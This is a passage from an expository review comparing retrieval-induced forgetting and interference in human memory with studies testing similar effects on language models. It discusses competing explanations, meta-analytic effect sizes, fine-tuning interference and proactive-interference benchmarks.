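Michael Anderson attributes this effect to inhibition. The prompt "Fruit Or___" also brings "banana" to mind, and people suppress it to settle on "orange". The suppression outlasts the practice. Weak members such as "guava" rarely come to mind, so people don't need to suppress them. On this account, the memory of "banana" itself becomes less accessible, so people should have trouble recalling it even from a new cue such as "yellow". Rereading "Fruit Orange" should do no harm, because people don't have to search their memory and other fruits don't compete. How much people improve at recalling "orange" should also be a poor predictor of how much worse they get at recalling "banana".

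A second explanation is blocking, which is close to what ACT-R implies. Practice strengthens the link between "fruit" and "orange", so at the test "orange" comes to mind in place of "banana". The memory of "banana" is unchanged, so people should be able to recall it when given a new cue that does not also lead to "orange". Rereading should also cause forgetting if it strengthens the link as much as retrieval does, and the more practice improves recall of "orange", the more it should impair recall of "banana".

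Bäuml and Kliegl (2017), in *Retrieval-Induced Remembering and Forgetting*, also describe an explanation based on context. People associate what they learn with their state of mind at the time, and the effort of retrieval changes that state, so they remember study and practice as separate episodes. At the test, "fruit" takes them back to the practice episode, in which "banana" never appeared. The name of an unpractised category takes them back to the study episode, which contains all its members. A new cue should therefore remove the forgetting. Rereading should not cause forgetting unless something else changes people's state of mind between study and rereading. Strengthening "orange" plays no role in this explanation, so it gives no reason to expect gains and losses to rise together.

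If blocking is the correct explanation, someone could manipulate people into failing to recall a fact by repeating a competitor to them often enough, whereas if inhibition is correct, people would have to try to retrieve the competitor themselves. Blocking is also the easiest of the three explanations to apply to a language model, because it requires only a stronger competitor when the question is asked.

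### Weighing the explanations

In *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*, Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014) combined 512 samples from 143 papers. They measured forgetting as the difference in recall between baseline and related items, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.35, or about 9 percentage points in recall, which is between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

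| Studies | Samples | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Order of recall not controlled | 256 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Order of recall controlled | 280 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| New cue | 67 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Rereading instead of retrieval | 17 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Prompts with no possible answer | 11 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
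| Recalling the category from the member | 7 | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.71 |
| Strong members, order controlled | 4 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Weak members, order controlled | 4 | 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.39 |

Controlling the order of recall roughly halves the effect, so much of the forgetting in these studies arises during the final test. The remaining forgetting still occurs with a different cue, as inhibition predicts, but it is smaller.

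Critics reply that people who see "yellow" may silently think of "fruit", which would let "orange" block "banana". Bäuml and Kliegl describe a 2013 experiment that tested this by briefly showing the category name after the new cue. If the critics were right, this should have increased the forgetting, but it reduced it. In another experiment, people took longer to recognise a string of letters as a real word when the word was an unpractised related item. The task did not require them to recall anything from the study list, so blocking has trouble explaining the delay.

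Rereading causes almost no forgetting on average, which seems to favour inhibition over blocking. Raaijmakers and Jakab, who favour blocking, reply that retrieval practice without feedback greatly strengthens only the words people succeed in retrieving, whereas rereading strengthens every word a little. The two can therefore produce the same average recall of practised words but very different amounts of competition. The context explanation also fits the result, and its supporters found that rereading did cause forgetting when they changed people's context beforehand. In later experiments, however, people described a holiday or their parents' home between study and rereading, and no significant forgetting followed.

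Blocking has more difficulty explaining why people forget after prompts with no possible answer. No fruit completes "Fruit Wo___", so people who try have no answer to strengthen, yet they later forget the fruits they studied about as much as after ordinary practice. Inhibition has difficulty explaining some results from experiments in which people recall the category. Given "Fr___ Orange", people have to recall "fruit", so other fruits should not compete and should not be inhibited. Some of these experiments still found forgetting, though the results varied widely.

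Inhibition also does not easily explain the results from 175 samples in which people learned the categories during the experiment, for example which objects were in a named person's house. These new associations should be weak, so on the inhibition account they should need little suppression. Yet the effect was 0.33, about the same as for familiar categories. These materials are also more like facts about a person than lists of fruit are, so the effect is relevant to such knowledge.

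Murayama and colleagues also tested whether larger gains on practised items go with more forgetting of related ones. Across experiments, each additional standard deviation of gain came with 0.19 more forgetting. The figure was 0.16 in experiments that did not control the order of recall, but only 0.02 in the 52 samples that did. Other researchers had looked for the link across participants within a single experiment and found only small, non-significant correlations. Supporters of inhibition take both results as evidence against blocking.

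Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, showed that the test across participants was almost certain to produce the result it did. He simulated 10,000 experiments, each with 32 participants, using a model that contains competition but no inhibition. In the model, a person samples a memory according to the choice rule, tries to reconstruct the word from it, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. Each successful retrieval strengthens the item.

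The simulated participants gained 12.8 points on practised items and lost 10.2 on related ones. The test gave a separate cue for each word, so blocking can cause forgetting even when the experimenter controls the order of recall. But the average correlation between gain and loss was only 0.02, and it was statistically significant in just 6.4% of the experiments. In a version where practice strengthened items by a fixed amount for each participant, Raaijmakers replaced each simulated success or failure with its underlying probability. The correlation rose to 0.66 because chance variation in recall no longer hid the link.

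Chance has such a large effect because each participant's gain and loss are each the difference between two scores out of 16. Even when Raaijmakers made the underlying probabilities of recalling practised and related items perfectly dependent on each other, the average correlation was 0.125, and only 16.8% of experiments would have detected it.

The objection is weaker against the comparison across experiments, where averaging over participants removes much of this noise. Raaijmakers doubts the value of this comparison for a different reason, arguing that even if blocking is correct, experiments with large gains need not have large losses. The confidence interval for experiments that controlled the order (−0.12 to 0.16) includes the size of the link found in the uncontrolled experiments, so the two groups may not differ.

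The missing correlation is therefore poor evidence against blocking. The results with new cues and unanswerable prompts are better evidence, though they do not rule out blocking as a partial cause. Most supporters of inhibition accept that competition contributes. Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, reported a reanalysis and a failure to replicate, and the review *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* still describes the mechanism as debated.

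### Selective questions and false details

Police interviews resemble the practice phase because officers ask witnesses about only some details of an event. Bäuml and Kliegl describe a 1995 experiment in which people saw slides of the aftermath of a theft and then answered repeated questions about selected details. The participants later remembered those details better and the other details of the scene worse.

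This kind of forgetting may make people more susceptible to false information. In *New evidence on the suggestibility of memory*, Saunders and MacLeod (2002) found that people were more likely to report misleading information received after an event when it concerned details that selective retrieval had made harder to recall. Both the forgetting and the errors appeared when 24 hours separated study from retrieval practice, but not when 24 hours separated practice from the final test.

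MacLeod and Saunders (2005), in *The role of inhibitory control in the production of misinformation effects*, followed this up with 150 participants and new cues at the test. False details affected people's answers only when they were about items that should have been inhibited, either directly or through a link to another category. This is the closest human parallel to the manipulation that concerns users of language models, because an interviewer who asks only about true facts makes the witness more open to a falsehood about something the questions left out.

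The same two researchers ran both studies. Later work by others has mostly addressed a different question, whether recalling a whole event before hearing a false account makes people more suggestible. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) describes greater suggestibility as the usual result, but according to its title the effect can go either way depending on the retention interval. Selective forgetting does not obviously explain an increase, because people have just practised the details that the false account later changes.

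People who repeat a false detail may still be able to recognise the true one. *Does Reactivating a Witnessed Memory Increase Its Susceptibility to Impairment* reproduced the increase in suggestibility, then gave people a choice between the true detail and a new one, leaving out the false detail they had heard. If the false account had damaged the original memory, people who had recalled the event beforehand should have chosen the true detail less often, but there was no evidence of such damage. These experiments did not involve selective practice, so they do not show whether the same is true of the facts in MacLeod and Saunders's study.

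### How long the forgetting lasts and what prevents it

Several early studies found that retrieval-induced forgetting was gone after 24 hours. Studies that found longer effects often tested the same items twice, so success on the first test could have helped people on the second.

Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012, *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting*) avoided this by testing half the items after five minutes and half after a week. Their 64 students practised by naming category members that were not on the study list, such as "mango", so no practised word could interfere by appearing on the test. After five rounds of practice, recall of related items was 15.3 points lower than recall of baseline items at five minutes and 8.9 points lower at one week. The students had completed only 31–41% of the practice prompts, which is further evidence that failed retrieval attempts can cause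 forgetting. With three rounds of practice, the difference after a week was 5.3 points.

So the forgetting can last a week, at least after repeated practice. Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.09 in samples tested after a day or more, but many of these samples used connected texts, and practicing part of a connected text sometimes helps people recall the rest. Among the samples that didn't use such texts, the delayed effect was 0.40, about as large as the same-day effect.

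Rereading the facts removes the effect. In the same experiment by Storm and colleagues, students reread some of the categories for one second per word between rounds of practice, and they showed no significant forgetting in those categories at either delay. An earlier study from the same group reported that forgotten items benefit more than others from rereading. FORRT's *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, an entry in a replication database, records one attempt to replicate that study, which failed. The extra benefit is therefore doubtful, though rereading again protected against forgetting in the 2012 experiment.

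Better learning may also reduce forgetting. In experiments with category-member pairs, Murayama and colleagues found that people forgot less when they had more time to study each pair. This is consistent with strong members being more vulnerable, because their strength comes from a lifelong association with the category, not from studying the list carefully.

Connections between the facts also reduce this forgetting, as they reduce the fan effect. Murayama and colleagues compared connected texts with versions that disrupted the connections, for instance by reordering the sentences. The forgetting effect was 0.25 for the disrupted texts and 0.01 for the connected ones. In a connected text, recalling one fact can lead to the next, so people do not depend entirely on the cue the facts share.

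## Memory tests from psychology given to language models

The study list of a fan experiment fits in a prompt, so a language model can take almost the same test that people took in 1974. The main difference is that people had to answer from memory, while the model still has the list in its prompt when it answers. Such tests therefore measure competition among facts in a prompt and are only indirect evidence about facts stored in the model's weights.

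### The fan experiment as a prompt

Roberts and colleagues copied the original experiment most closely. Their prompt contained 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", with the same arrangement of fans as in 1974. They reassigned the occupations and places at random for every trial, so that natural pairs such as a priest in a church would not favour any condition. Two worked examples followed the list, one with the answer "present" and one with "absent". The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is", and Roberts and colleagues recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word.

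Roberts and colleagues ran this test on two small open models from 2023, Mistral and SOLAR, which are not independent cases because SOLAR was built from Mistral. To guard against quirks of a single network, they made 50 copies of each model, switched off a random selection of neurons in each copy, and took the median probability. The method comes from *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023). A copy's disabled neurons stay off throughout, so each copy completes the whole test as a human participant would, but nobody knows how closely such a population resembles a group of people.

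When a person-place pair was not in the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability the more facts the list contained about the person. More facts about the place also made "absent" less likely in Mistral, though the effect was weaker, but made it more likely in SOLAR. When the pair was in the list, neither the number of facts about the person nor the number about the place had a significant effect in either model.

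Roberts and colleagues compare the stronger effect of the person to the differential fan effect that Radvansky and Zacks found in humans. The comparison is loose, because Radvansky and Zacks found no fan effect for places, whereas SOLAR shows a reversed one. The difference between person and place could also come from the wording of the question, which always put the person right before the answer.

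Unlike Anderson's later experiments on people, the test does not separate fan from frequency. Each fact appears once, so a person who appears in three facts is also mentioned three times. Roberts and colleagues also asked about people and places that are not in the list, which have a fan of zero. A model can reject those pairs simply because a word is new, whereas every word in Anderson's foils was familiar.

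### Typicality in place of fan

In the other design, Roberts and colleagues replaced fan with typicality, which is how good an example of its category people consider something. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. For each of ten categories, they put a random half of about 60 members in the prompt and asked whether a given member was in the list. They argue that typical members have more in common with the rest of the category and so have more competitors, which would make the fan effect a special case of typicality.

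Roberts and colleagues tested six models. When an item really was absent, Mistral and SOLAR were less likely to produce "absent" for typical items than for unusual ones, across a range of categories. RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no significant correlation, although Llama 3 showed a slight tendency in the same direction. Only the two models that had shown the effect were then given the person-place test, so it is not known how the other four would have done on it.

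Typicality differs from both fan and frequency, though typical things also tend to be mentioned more often in text. A model could produce the same result by simple guessing, without any competition. A list of birds probably includes a robin, so a model that is uncertain about the list should lean towards "present" for a robin and "absent" for a penguin. The same guessing should make "present" more likely for typical items that are in the list, which happened in Mistral, but SOLAR showed no consistent pattern for those items.

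### Why only absent items showed the effect

Roberts and colleagues had not expected the effect to be limited to absent items. They suggest that it requires uncertainty, which disappears once the model finds an item in the list. When the model doesn't find an item, it could still have overlooked it, and a common item is easier to overlook than a strange one. They compare this to looking for a card in a deck.

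People can show the effect without being uncertain about the answer. Those tested in 1974 slowed down but made few errors. However, they had no list to look at, and the effect was measured in their response times. Competition can have little visible effect on a model's probabilities once the probability of "present" is close to one.

How Roberts and colleagues filtered the data adds to the doubt. To analyse only correct answers, as Anderson had, they dropped any answer whose probability fell below a "noise floor". They chose the floors from the pattern of the results. The floors ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 across all the tests, and for absent pairs they were 0.3 in Mistral and 0.45 in SOLAR. An absent pair would therefore pass the filter if Mistral gave "absent" a probability of 0.35 and "present" 0.6, even though the model favoured the wrong answer. The filter also removes cases in which competition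 was strong enough to cause an error. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weak compared with the probabilities themselves and may not cause models to fail.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that models made more errors about facts that shared a person or place with other facts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 32 person-place pairs and asked about each pair and an equal number of recombined ones. The model answered 99.1% of the questions correctly when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice. Mistral and Llama 3 showed the same trend, though with one run per condition.

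Cao and colleagues' larger experiment used 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. For each question, they computed the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to the probability of "new". A positive value means the model classifies the pair as studied.

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| New pairs wrongly accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
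| Mean log-odds, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean log-odds, new pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

This tests the uncertainty account, because Roberts and colleagues had proposed that a much longer list might produce a fan effect for present items too. The longer list did not produce one, and the model became more confident about studied pairs as the fan rose. ACT-R also predicts the opposite of this result. In calculations by Fisher and colleagues, a memory with large fans rejects most of the true facts it holds, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all the true pairs and half of the false ones.

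Cao and colleagues favour a different theory of human memory, called global matching, in which a question seems more familiar the more it resembles all the items on the list combined. An object with 20 locations partly matches 20 studied pairs, so any question about it seems more familiar, whether the pair is true or false. This explains both columns of the table without appealing to uncertainty. The gap between the two means also shrank, from 11.3 to 8.3, so a greater readiness to say "old" does not fully account for the change.

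The size of the effect is uncertain because fan and frequency rise together here as well. The model also answered all the questions in one long conversation, so an object with a fan of 20 came up in about 40 questions. False acceptances rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% at the end. The description of the materials doesn't explain how the new pairs were formed. Twenty objects and twenty locations form only 400 pairs, and at a fan of 20 all of them would be on the list, so the new pairs must have come from some other combination. The effect began at a fan of three, where this problem does not arise, but fans of one and two hardly differed, unlike in the shorter test.

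### Forgetting caused by use

When people recall a fact, their memory of competing facts changes. A language model's weights stay the same when it answers a question, so asking about Karpathy's doctorate in a thousand separate conversations will not make his master's degree harder to recall in the next one. Answering questions can cause forgetting only within a conversation, where earlier answers become part of the prompt, or through later training that changes the weights. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also distinguishes competition in a prompt from forgetting through training.

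Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, tested whether language models show negation-induced forgetting within a conversation. People who see someone drink white wine and correctly answer "no" when asked whether it was red are more likely to forget the wine than people who correctly answer "yes" when asked whether it was white. The models read a 62-sentence story about two students, Montse and Jordi, then judged 22 statements, some true ("The person who is a psychology student is Montse") and some false ("The person who is an informatics student is Montse"). Later they had to recall as much of the story as possible, in most runs after an unrelated coding task.

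Capuano and colleagues found that, in 40 conversations, ChatGPT-3.5 forgot significantly more of what it had denied than of what it had affirmed (p = .03). They then ran 100 conversations with each of two stronger models. The difference was about 1 percentage point in GPT-4o mini (p = .058) and 0.1 points in Llama 3 70B (p = .92). Both models remembered nearly everything, which left little room for a difference.

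Even the result for ChatGPT-3.5 may not show forgetting. A true statement repeats the fact in the prompt, while a false one adds a wrong version, so affirmed facts have the advantage of appearing more often. Evidence that denial harms memory would require the model to remember denied facts worse than facts it was never asked about. ChatGPT-3.5 showed no overall difference in memory between the sentences it had judged and those it had not. Llama 3 remembered the unjudged sentences 4.4 points worse, but the questions could have either helped it remember the judged sentences or hurt its memory of the others.

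In retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling one item makes competing items harder to recall. Li and Wang's *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* tested for this more directly. They had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models elaborate on one of several related items in a prompt, then measured recall of the others. Recall fell by 11.2 percentage points in the model with 7 billion weights and by 24.9 points in the one with 72 billion, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to small models.

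Prompting the models to list every item by name after the elaboration removed almost all of the loss. The same prompt given before the elaboration was half as effective in the smaller model and slightly harmful in the larger one. Li and Wang conclude that the list gives the model a fresh copy of the items to read from later in the conversation, rather than repairing access to the originals. In support, they found that the model's attention to the original items was lower after the list than before it.

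Recall got worse when Li and Wang stopped the model from attending to the elaboration. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the loss, which is that a strengthened competitor blocks recall, although cutting off part of a conversation can disrupt a model in other ways. Elaborating also differs from the brief retrieval practice that people did, because it adds a long passage on one topic. Comparing elaboration with an equally long passage about an unrelated item would show how much of the loss comes from competition and how much from the extra text.

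Repetition alone seems less harmful. When Cao and colleagues repeated one fact in their 32-pair list up to four extra times, GPT-4.1 recognised the other facts about as well as before. But this is a weak test of interference, because few or none of the other facts shared a person or place with the repeated one.

### Later training on some of the facts

To look for retrieval-induced forgetting in the weights, a researcher could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on some facts about an entity and then test the others. Hiatt and Jones, in *An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting*, explain the human effect in a version of ACT-R where studying a word strengthens its link to the cue and so weakens the cue's links to other words. Training does something similar when a question has several right answers. In the simplest case, where a training step adjusts the logits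 directly, they change by

Δzₐ = η(1 − pₐ) and Δzⱼ = −η pⱼ

where a is the answer in the training text, j is any other answer, p is the current probability and η is the size of the step. Take three universities with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training on the second lowers the logit of the first about seven times as much as that of the third. The strongest competitor loses the most, just as "orange" suffered more than "guava" in the experiments on people.

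Questions with one right answer each, such as Curie's birthplace and her workplace, compete less directly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* has a formula for how training on one fact changes the logit of answer y to a question about another subject:

change = η ⟨uᵧ, uₐ − ū⟩ ρ

Each u is the direction inside the network that represents an answer, and ū is the average of these directions weighted by the model's current probabilities. The angle brackets measure how much two directions agree, and ρ measures how much the internal representations of the two subjects overlap. The formula covers different subjects under the same relation. If it also holds for two questions about one person, ρ should be large because both questions contain the same name, and a newly learned fact about Curie should intrude on the model's answers to other questions about her.

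The formula also implies that practising well-known facts does little harm. If the model is already almost certain of the trained answer, ū is nearly equal to uₐ and the change is close to zero. The experiments fit this. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew, its accuracy on other known facts about the same relations stayed at about 96%. When they added 8,000 facts it did not know, accuracy on those other facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports the same contrast with invented people: training on new people quickly wiped out recall of the old ones, but further training on some of the old people did not. In humans, by contrast, practising well-known facts does cause forgetting of competing facts.

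Much of what a model seems to forget when it learns new facts is still stored but inaccessible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained it on half of those questions, and it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. This procedure recovered 96% even at the end of the training on new people.

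In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) examined how a model answers after losing a fact. They trained Qwen3 on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if they had taught each fact by repeating a single statement, and 46% if they had used 24 varied examples per fact. Retention of an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later facts, not on how they taught that fact. Among facts the model could no longer use, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Yet the model still gave the original statements a much higher probability than before it learned them, keeping about 69% of the gain in log-probability.

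These errors look like retroactive interference, but a shared entity cannot be the cause because the facts were about different things. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the internal representations of all facts share a component, and that training on new facts shifts this component towards the new answers. For old facts whose answers differ, the new answers then outscore the correct ones, even though the network still distinguishes the old facts from one another. In a network trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift eliminated the sudden collapse, but a slower erosion of individual facts remained. In this account, the damage depends on which answers are frequent in recent training, not on the fan of an entity.

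No published experiment appears to have trained a model further on some facts about an entity and then tested it on the others. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) comes close, but it concerns changing several facts about one subject at once rather than practising them. A direct test could follow the design of Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994). Researchers would teach a model six facts about each of many invented people, then train it further on three of the facts about half of them. They would compare its recall of the other three facts with its recall of facts about the people who received no further training. Each person would have the same number of facts, and the tested facts would appear equally often in training, so any extra forgetting would come from practising the other facts about the same person.

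## Prompts in which one item takes many successive values

Records that people give to language models often contain several values for the same item. A hospital log might give a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A doctor who asks for the current reading wants only the last one, but the earlier readings share the same cue, the patient's blood pressure, and remain in the prompt. In proactive interference, earlier readings disturb recall of a later one. In retroactive interference, later readings make it harder to recall the first.

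Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, test this situation with a prompt that contains a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: hook remover" and "visual art: Pollock". The words before the colon are a key, and each new value replaces the key's previous one. The main experiment has 46 keys, all names of categories, and each takes between 3 and 400 different values from its category. The keys come in random order, except that the same key never appears twice in a row. At the end, the model has to give the current value of every key. The prompt names the keys before and after the stream, so the model is told from the start what to track.

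Each update links one more value to the key, which raises its fan by one. At 400 values, the fan is far larger than people could learn in one session. The key also appears once more with each update, while each value usually appears only once, and the prompt grows from 138 pairs to 18,400. The word "current" completes the cue, so that only one value fits it.

### The shape of the decline

Wang and Sun tested about 35 models and finished in May 2025. Accuracy fell in all of them as the updates accumulated. The decline was roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly. On a web page about the project, Wang gives example accuracies for GPT-4.1 of 100% at 2 updates per key, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. In most of the errors, the models answered with an older value of the same key.

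The choice rule from human memory research predicts a similar curve. Suppose each old value matches the question only 2% as well as the current value does. The current value is then chosen 98% of the time when there is one old value, 82% when there are 11 and 11% when there are 399. Between about 80% and 20%, this curve is close to a straight line when the number of old values is plotted on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than this at 400 updates, but the calculation shows how hundreds of weakly matching old values could together outweigh the current one, even in a model that is good at telling new values from old ones.

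Wang and Sun compared models using an interference endurance score, the area under a model's accuracy curve when the number of updates is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In a regression with 30 models, larger models had higher scores (p = .005). The context window, the maximum length of text a model can read, made no difference (p = .89). Size and context window together explained 26% of the variation in scores. A model that accepts very long prompts is therefore not necessarily good at finding the newest value in them.

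### Separating fan from length

Because more updates also make the prompt longer, Wang and Sun ran a version with a constant length. The stream always had 46 keys, with 125 updates each in one set of tests and 350 in another. Within each set, only the number of keys that the model had to report varied. Accuracy again fell log-linearly as that number rose. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

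Neither length nor fan can explain this decline, because both were constant. The result also counts against a simple effect of fan, since Llama 4 Maverick could find the current value among more than a hundred old ones when it had only two keys to report. The decline came from having to give many answers at once.

Wang and Sun conclude that updates, keys and longer values all use up one limited resource, similar to human working memory. In their test of longer values, each key had 20 updates, and accuracy fell below 40% in every model as the values grew from one word to ten words run together. But long values could cause errors without any shared resource, because a model that copies each word correctly 90% of the time will get ten words in a row right only 35% of the time.

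The layout of the stream may add to the difficulty. With 46 keys in random order, the last values are typically scattered over roughly the final 200 pairs, among about 150 outdated ones, so finding them all takes more searching than Wang and Sun suggest. But searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy keeps falling after a dozen updates per key, while the last values hardly spread out any further.

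They also tried grouping all the updates for one key together, so that each current value came at the end of its block. Accuracy then stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and fell to almost zero beyond it. According to the notes to the public version of the test, giantfish-fly's *PI-LLM Bench*, this drop came at 50 to 100 updates for most models with fewer than 600 billion weights.

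Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated fan from length more cleanly. They asked about only one variable and filled the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines, so they could vary the number of old values without changing the length. The small model Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when there were no old values. In prompts of 20 lines, its accuracy was 91% with two old values and 51% with eight. In prompts of 80 lines, its accuracy was 70% with two and 38% with eight. Length therefore makes the interference worse, although it does little harm by itself. Of the 333 errors, 331 were old values of the same variable.

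Larger models could cope with more old values. With 64 old values in a 320-line prompt, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 attempts, all intrusions, and it made none in equally long prompts without old values. This is good evidence that competing values for the same cue cause errors. It does not separate the effect of fan (how many values the variable has had) from that of frequency (how often the variable is mentioned), because each update increases both. A researcher could separate them by comparing eight different old values with a single old value stated eight times.

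In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the fan and the frequency constant and moved a competing value. A user in a long conversation first preferred to learn visually, then switched to reading. A later message stated that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. With this message closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave old values 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% when it was farther away. GPT-4o never gave old values in either position. A true remark about an outdated fact can therefore lead a weak model to give that fact instead of the current one.

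The format of a test can hide such intrusions. On a separate set of questions about changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time in both free-answer and multiple-choice formats. But old preferences made up 82% of its free-answer errors and only 29% of its multiple-choice errors.

### Asking for the first value or the last

Sourav Chattaraj and Kanak Raj of Thomson Reuters used a similar stream in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* to compare the two directions of interference. They gave 39 models streams in which 46 categories took 3 to 300 values each, then asked for either the first or the last value of every category. Both questions used the same input, so fan, frequency and length did not differ between them.

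With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 50, accuracy on first values was still 96%. With 300, average accuracy was 24.6% for first values and 3% for last values. Chattaraj and Raj also calculated an endurance score for each question, and all 39 models scored lower on last values. The gap varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Score for first values | Score for last values |
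|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Some of these scores are doubtful. The formula for them is

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

where A(N) is the accuracy in percent with N values per category. A perfect model would score 187.7. GPT-5 supposedly scored 186.4 on first values, but its accuracy with 300 values was only 38%. Even if it had been perfect at all five smaller numbers, joining the measured points with straight lines would give a score of about 182. Two other models, o1 and o1-preview, have exactly the same score as GPT-5, although their accuracy with 300 values was 100% and 99%. Five more models, from three different companies, share a score of exactly 162.5. The averages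 across all models do fit the formula, so the overall decline is more trustworthy than the ranking of individual models.

The results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need similar caution. The six in the study averaged 178.0 on first values, compared with 150.3 for the other models, but their published scores on last values average only 54.5, compared with 90.6. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning strengthens memory for the first value but not the last. But o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0, which is what the formula gives for a model that is perfect with three values and always wrong with ten or more. Such a sudden drop looks more like missing answers than interference. Wang and Sun could test reasoning models only up to about 100 updates because the models exhausted their output limit. However, Chattaraj and Raj excluded answers in which they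 could read fewer than half of the categories, so the cause remains uncertain.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that model size explains 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for last values. From this and other differences, they infer two separate mechanisms, with superposition limiting memory for first values and attention limiting the choice of the last. But the sizes of the closed models are guesses, and they assign 1,760 billion weights to both GPT-4.1 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. Meta publishes the sizes of its Llama 3 models, and their scores for last values rise from 1.0 at 1 billion weights to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then fall to 57.2 at 405 billion. Size seems to help with last values over much of that range, as Wang and Sun found.

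### What the errors look like

Chattaraj and Raj classified 9,753 wrong answers about last values, including some from 15 further models that had not completed every test. Older values of the same category made up 56.1% of the errors, and values that appeared nowhere in the prompt made up 0.2%. In another 42.5%, the model gave no value. Intrusions therefore made up about 97% of the errors that contained a value. Errors about first values split similarly, with 46.0% intrusions, 0.9% invented values and 50.8% missing answers.

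Other findings are less consistent. Wang and Sun saw invented values become more common as updates accumulated. The studies also disagree about which old values intrude. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the most recent old value was the most common error, accounting for 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's intrusions with four old values and 44% with eight. Chattaraj and Raj found that intrusions came mostly from early in the stream when each category had three values, and on average from the middle when there were many. The 2026 workshop version of Wang and Sun's *Unable to Forget* describes a shift from recent old values towards the very earliest as updates increase.

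Accuracy on last values was also erratic in the study by Chattaraj and Raj. With 200 or more values per category, it alternated between more than 85% and less than 5% from one random stream to the next. If values competed separately within each category, a model would get some categories right and others wrong in every stream. The jumps suggest that something often affects the whole answer. For example, the model may have misunderstood which end of the stream to report or failed to produce the list.

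### Comparison with human memory

Chattaraj and Raj present their main result as the reverse of human memory, in which new material usually interferes with old material more than old does with new. They acknowledge that the human result depends on the procedure. People tested straight after learning mainly lose the older associations. After a delay, these associations can recover and start to interfere with the newer ones, and learning the older material thoroughly can also make it interfere more. A model answers without this delay and with the whole stream still in its prompt.

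The layout also makes first values easier to find. The stream opens with one pair for each of the 46 categories, so all the first values are in a single block, while the last values are scattered among outdated ones. This difference may account for part of the gap between the two questions. Testing a stream that ends with a similar block of last values would measure how much.

The claim that people find the task easy has little published support. Giantfish-fly puts human accuracy above 99% and refers readers to Wang and Sun's paper for exact numbers, but the paper contains no human data of its own. Someone who can see the list would presumably do well by reading it backwards, but that would not test memory.

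### Results for later models

The newest models in Wang and Sun's tests date from spring 2025, and those in the study by Chattaraj and Raj, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from later that year. Giantfish-fly states that GPT-5 and Grok 4 also fail the original test, but gives no scores for them.

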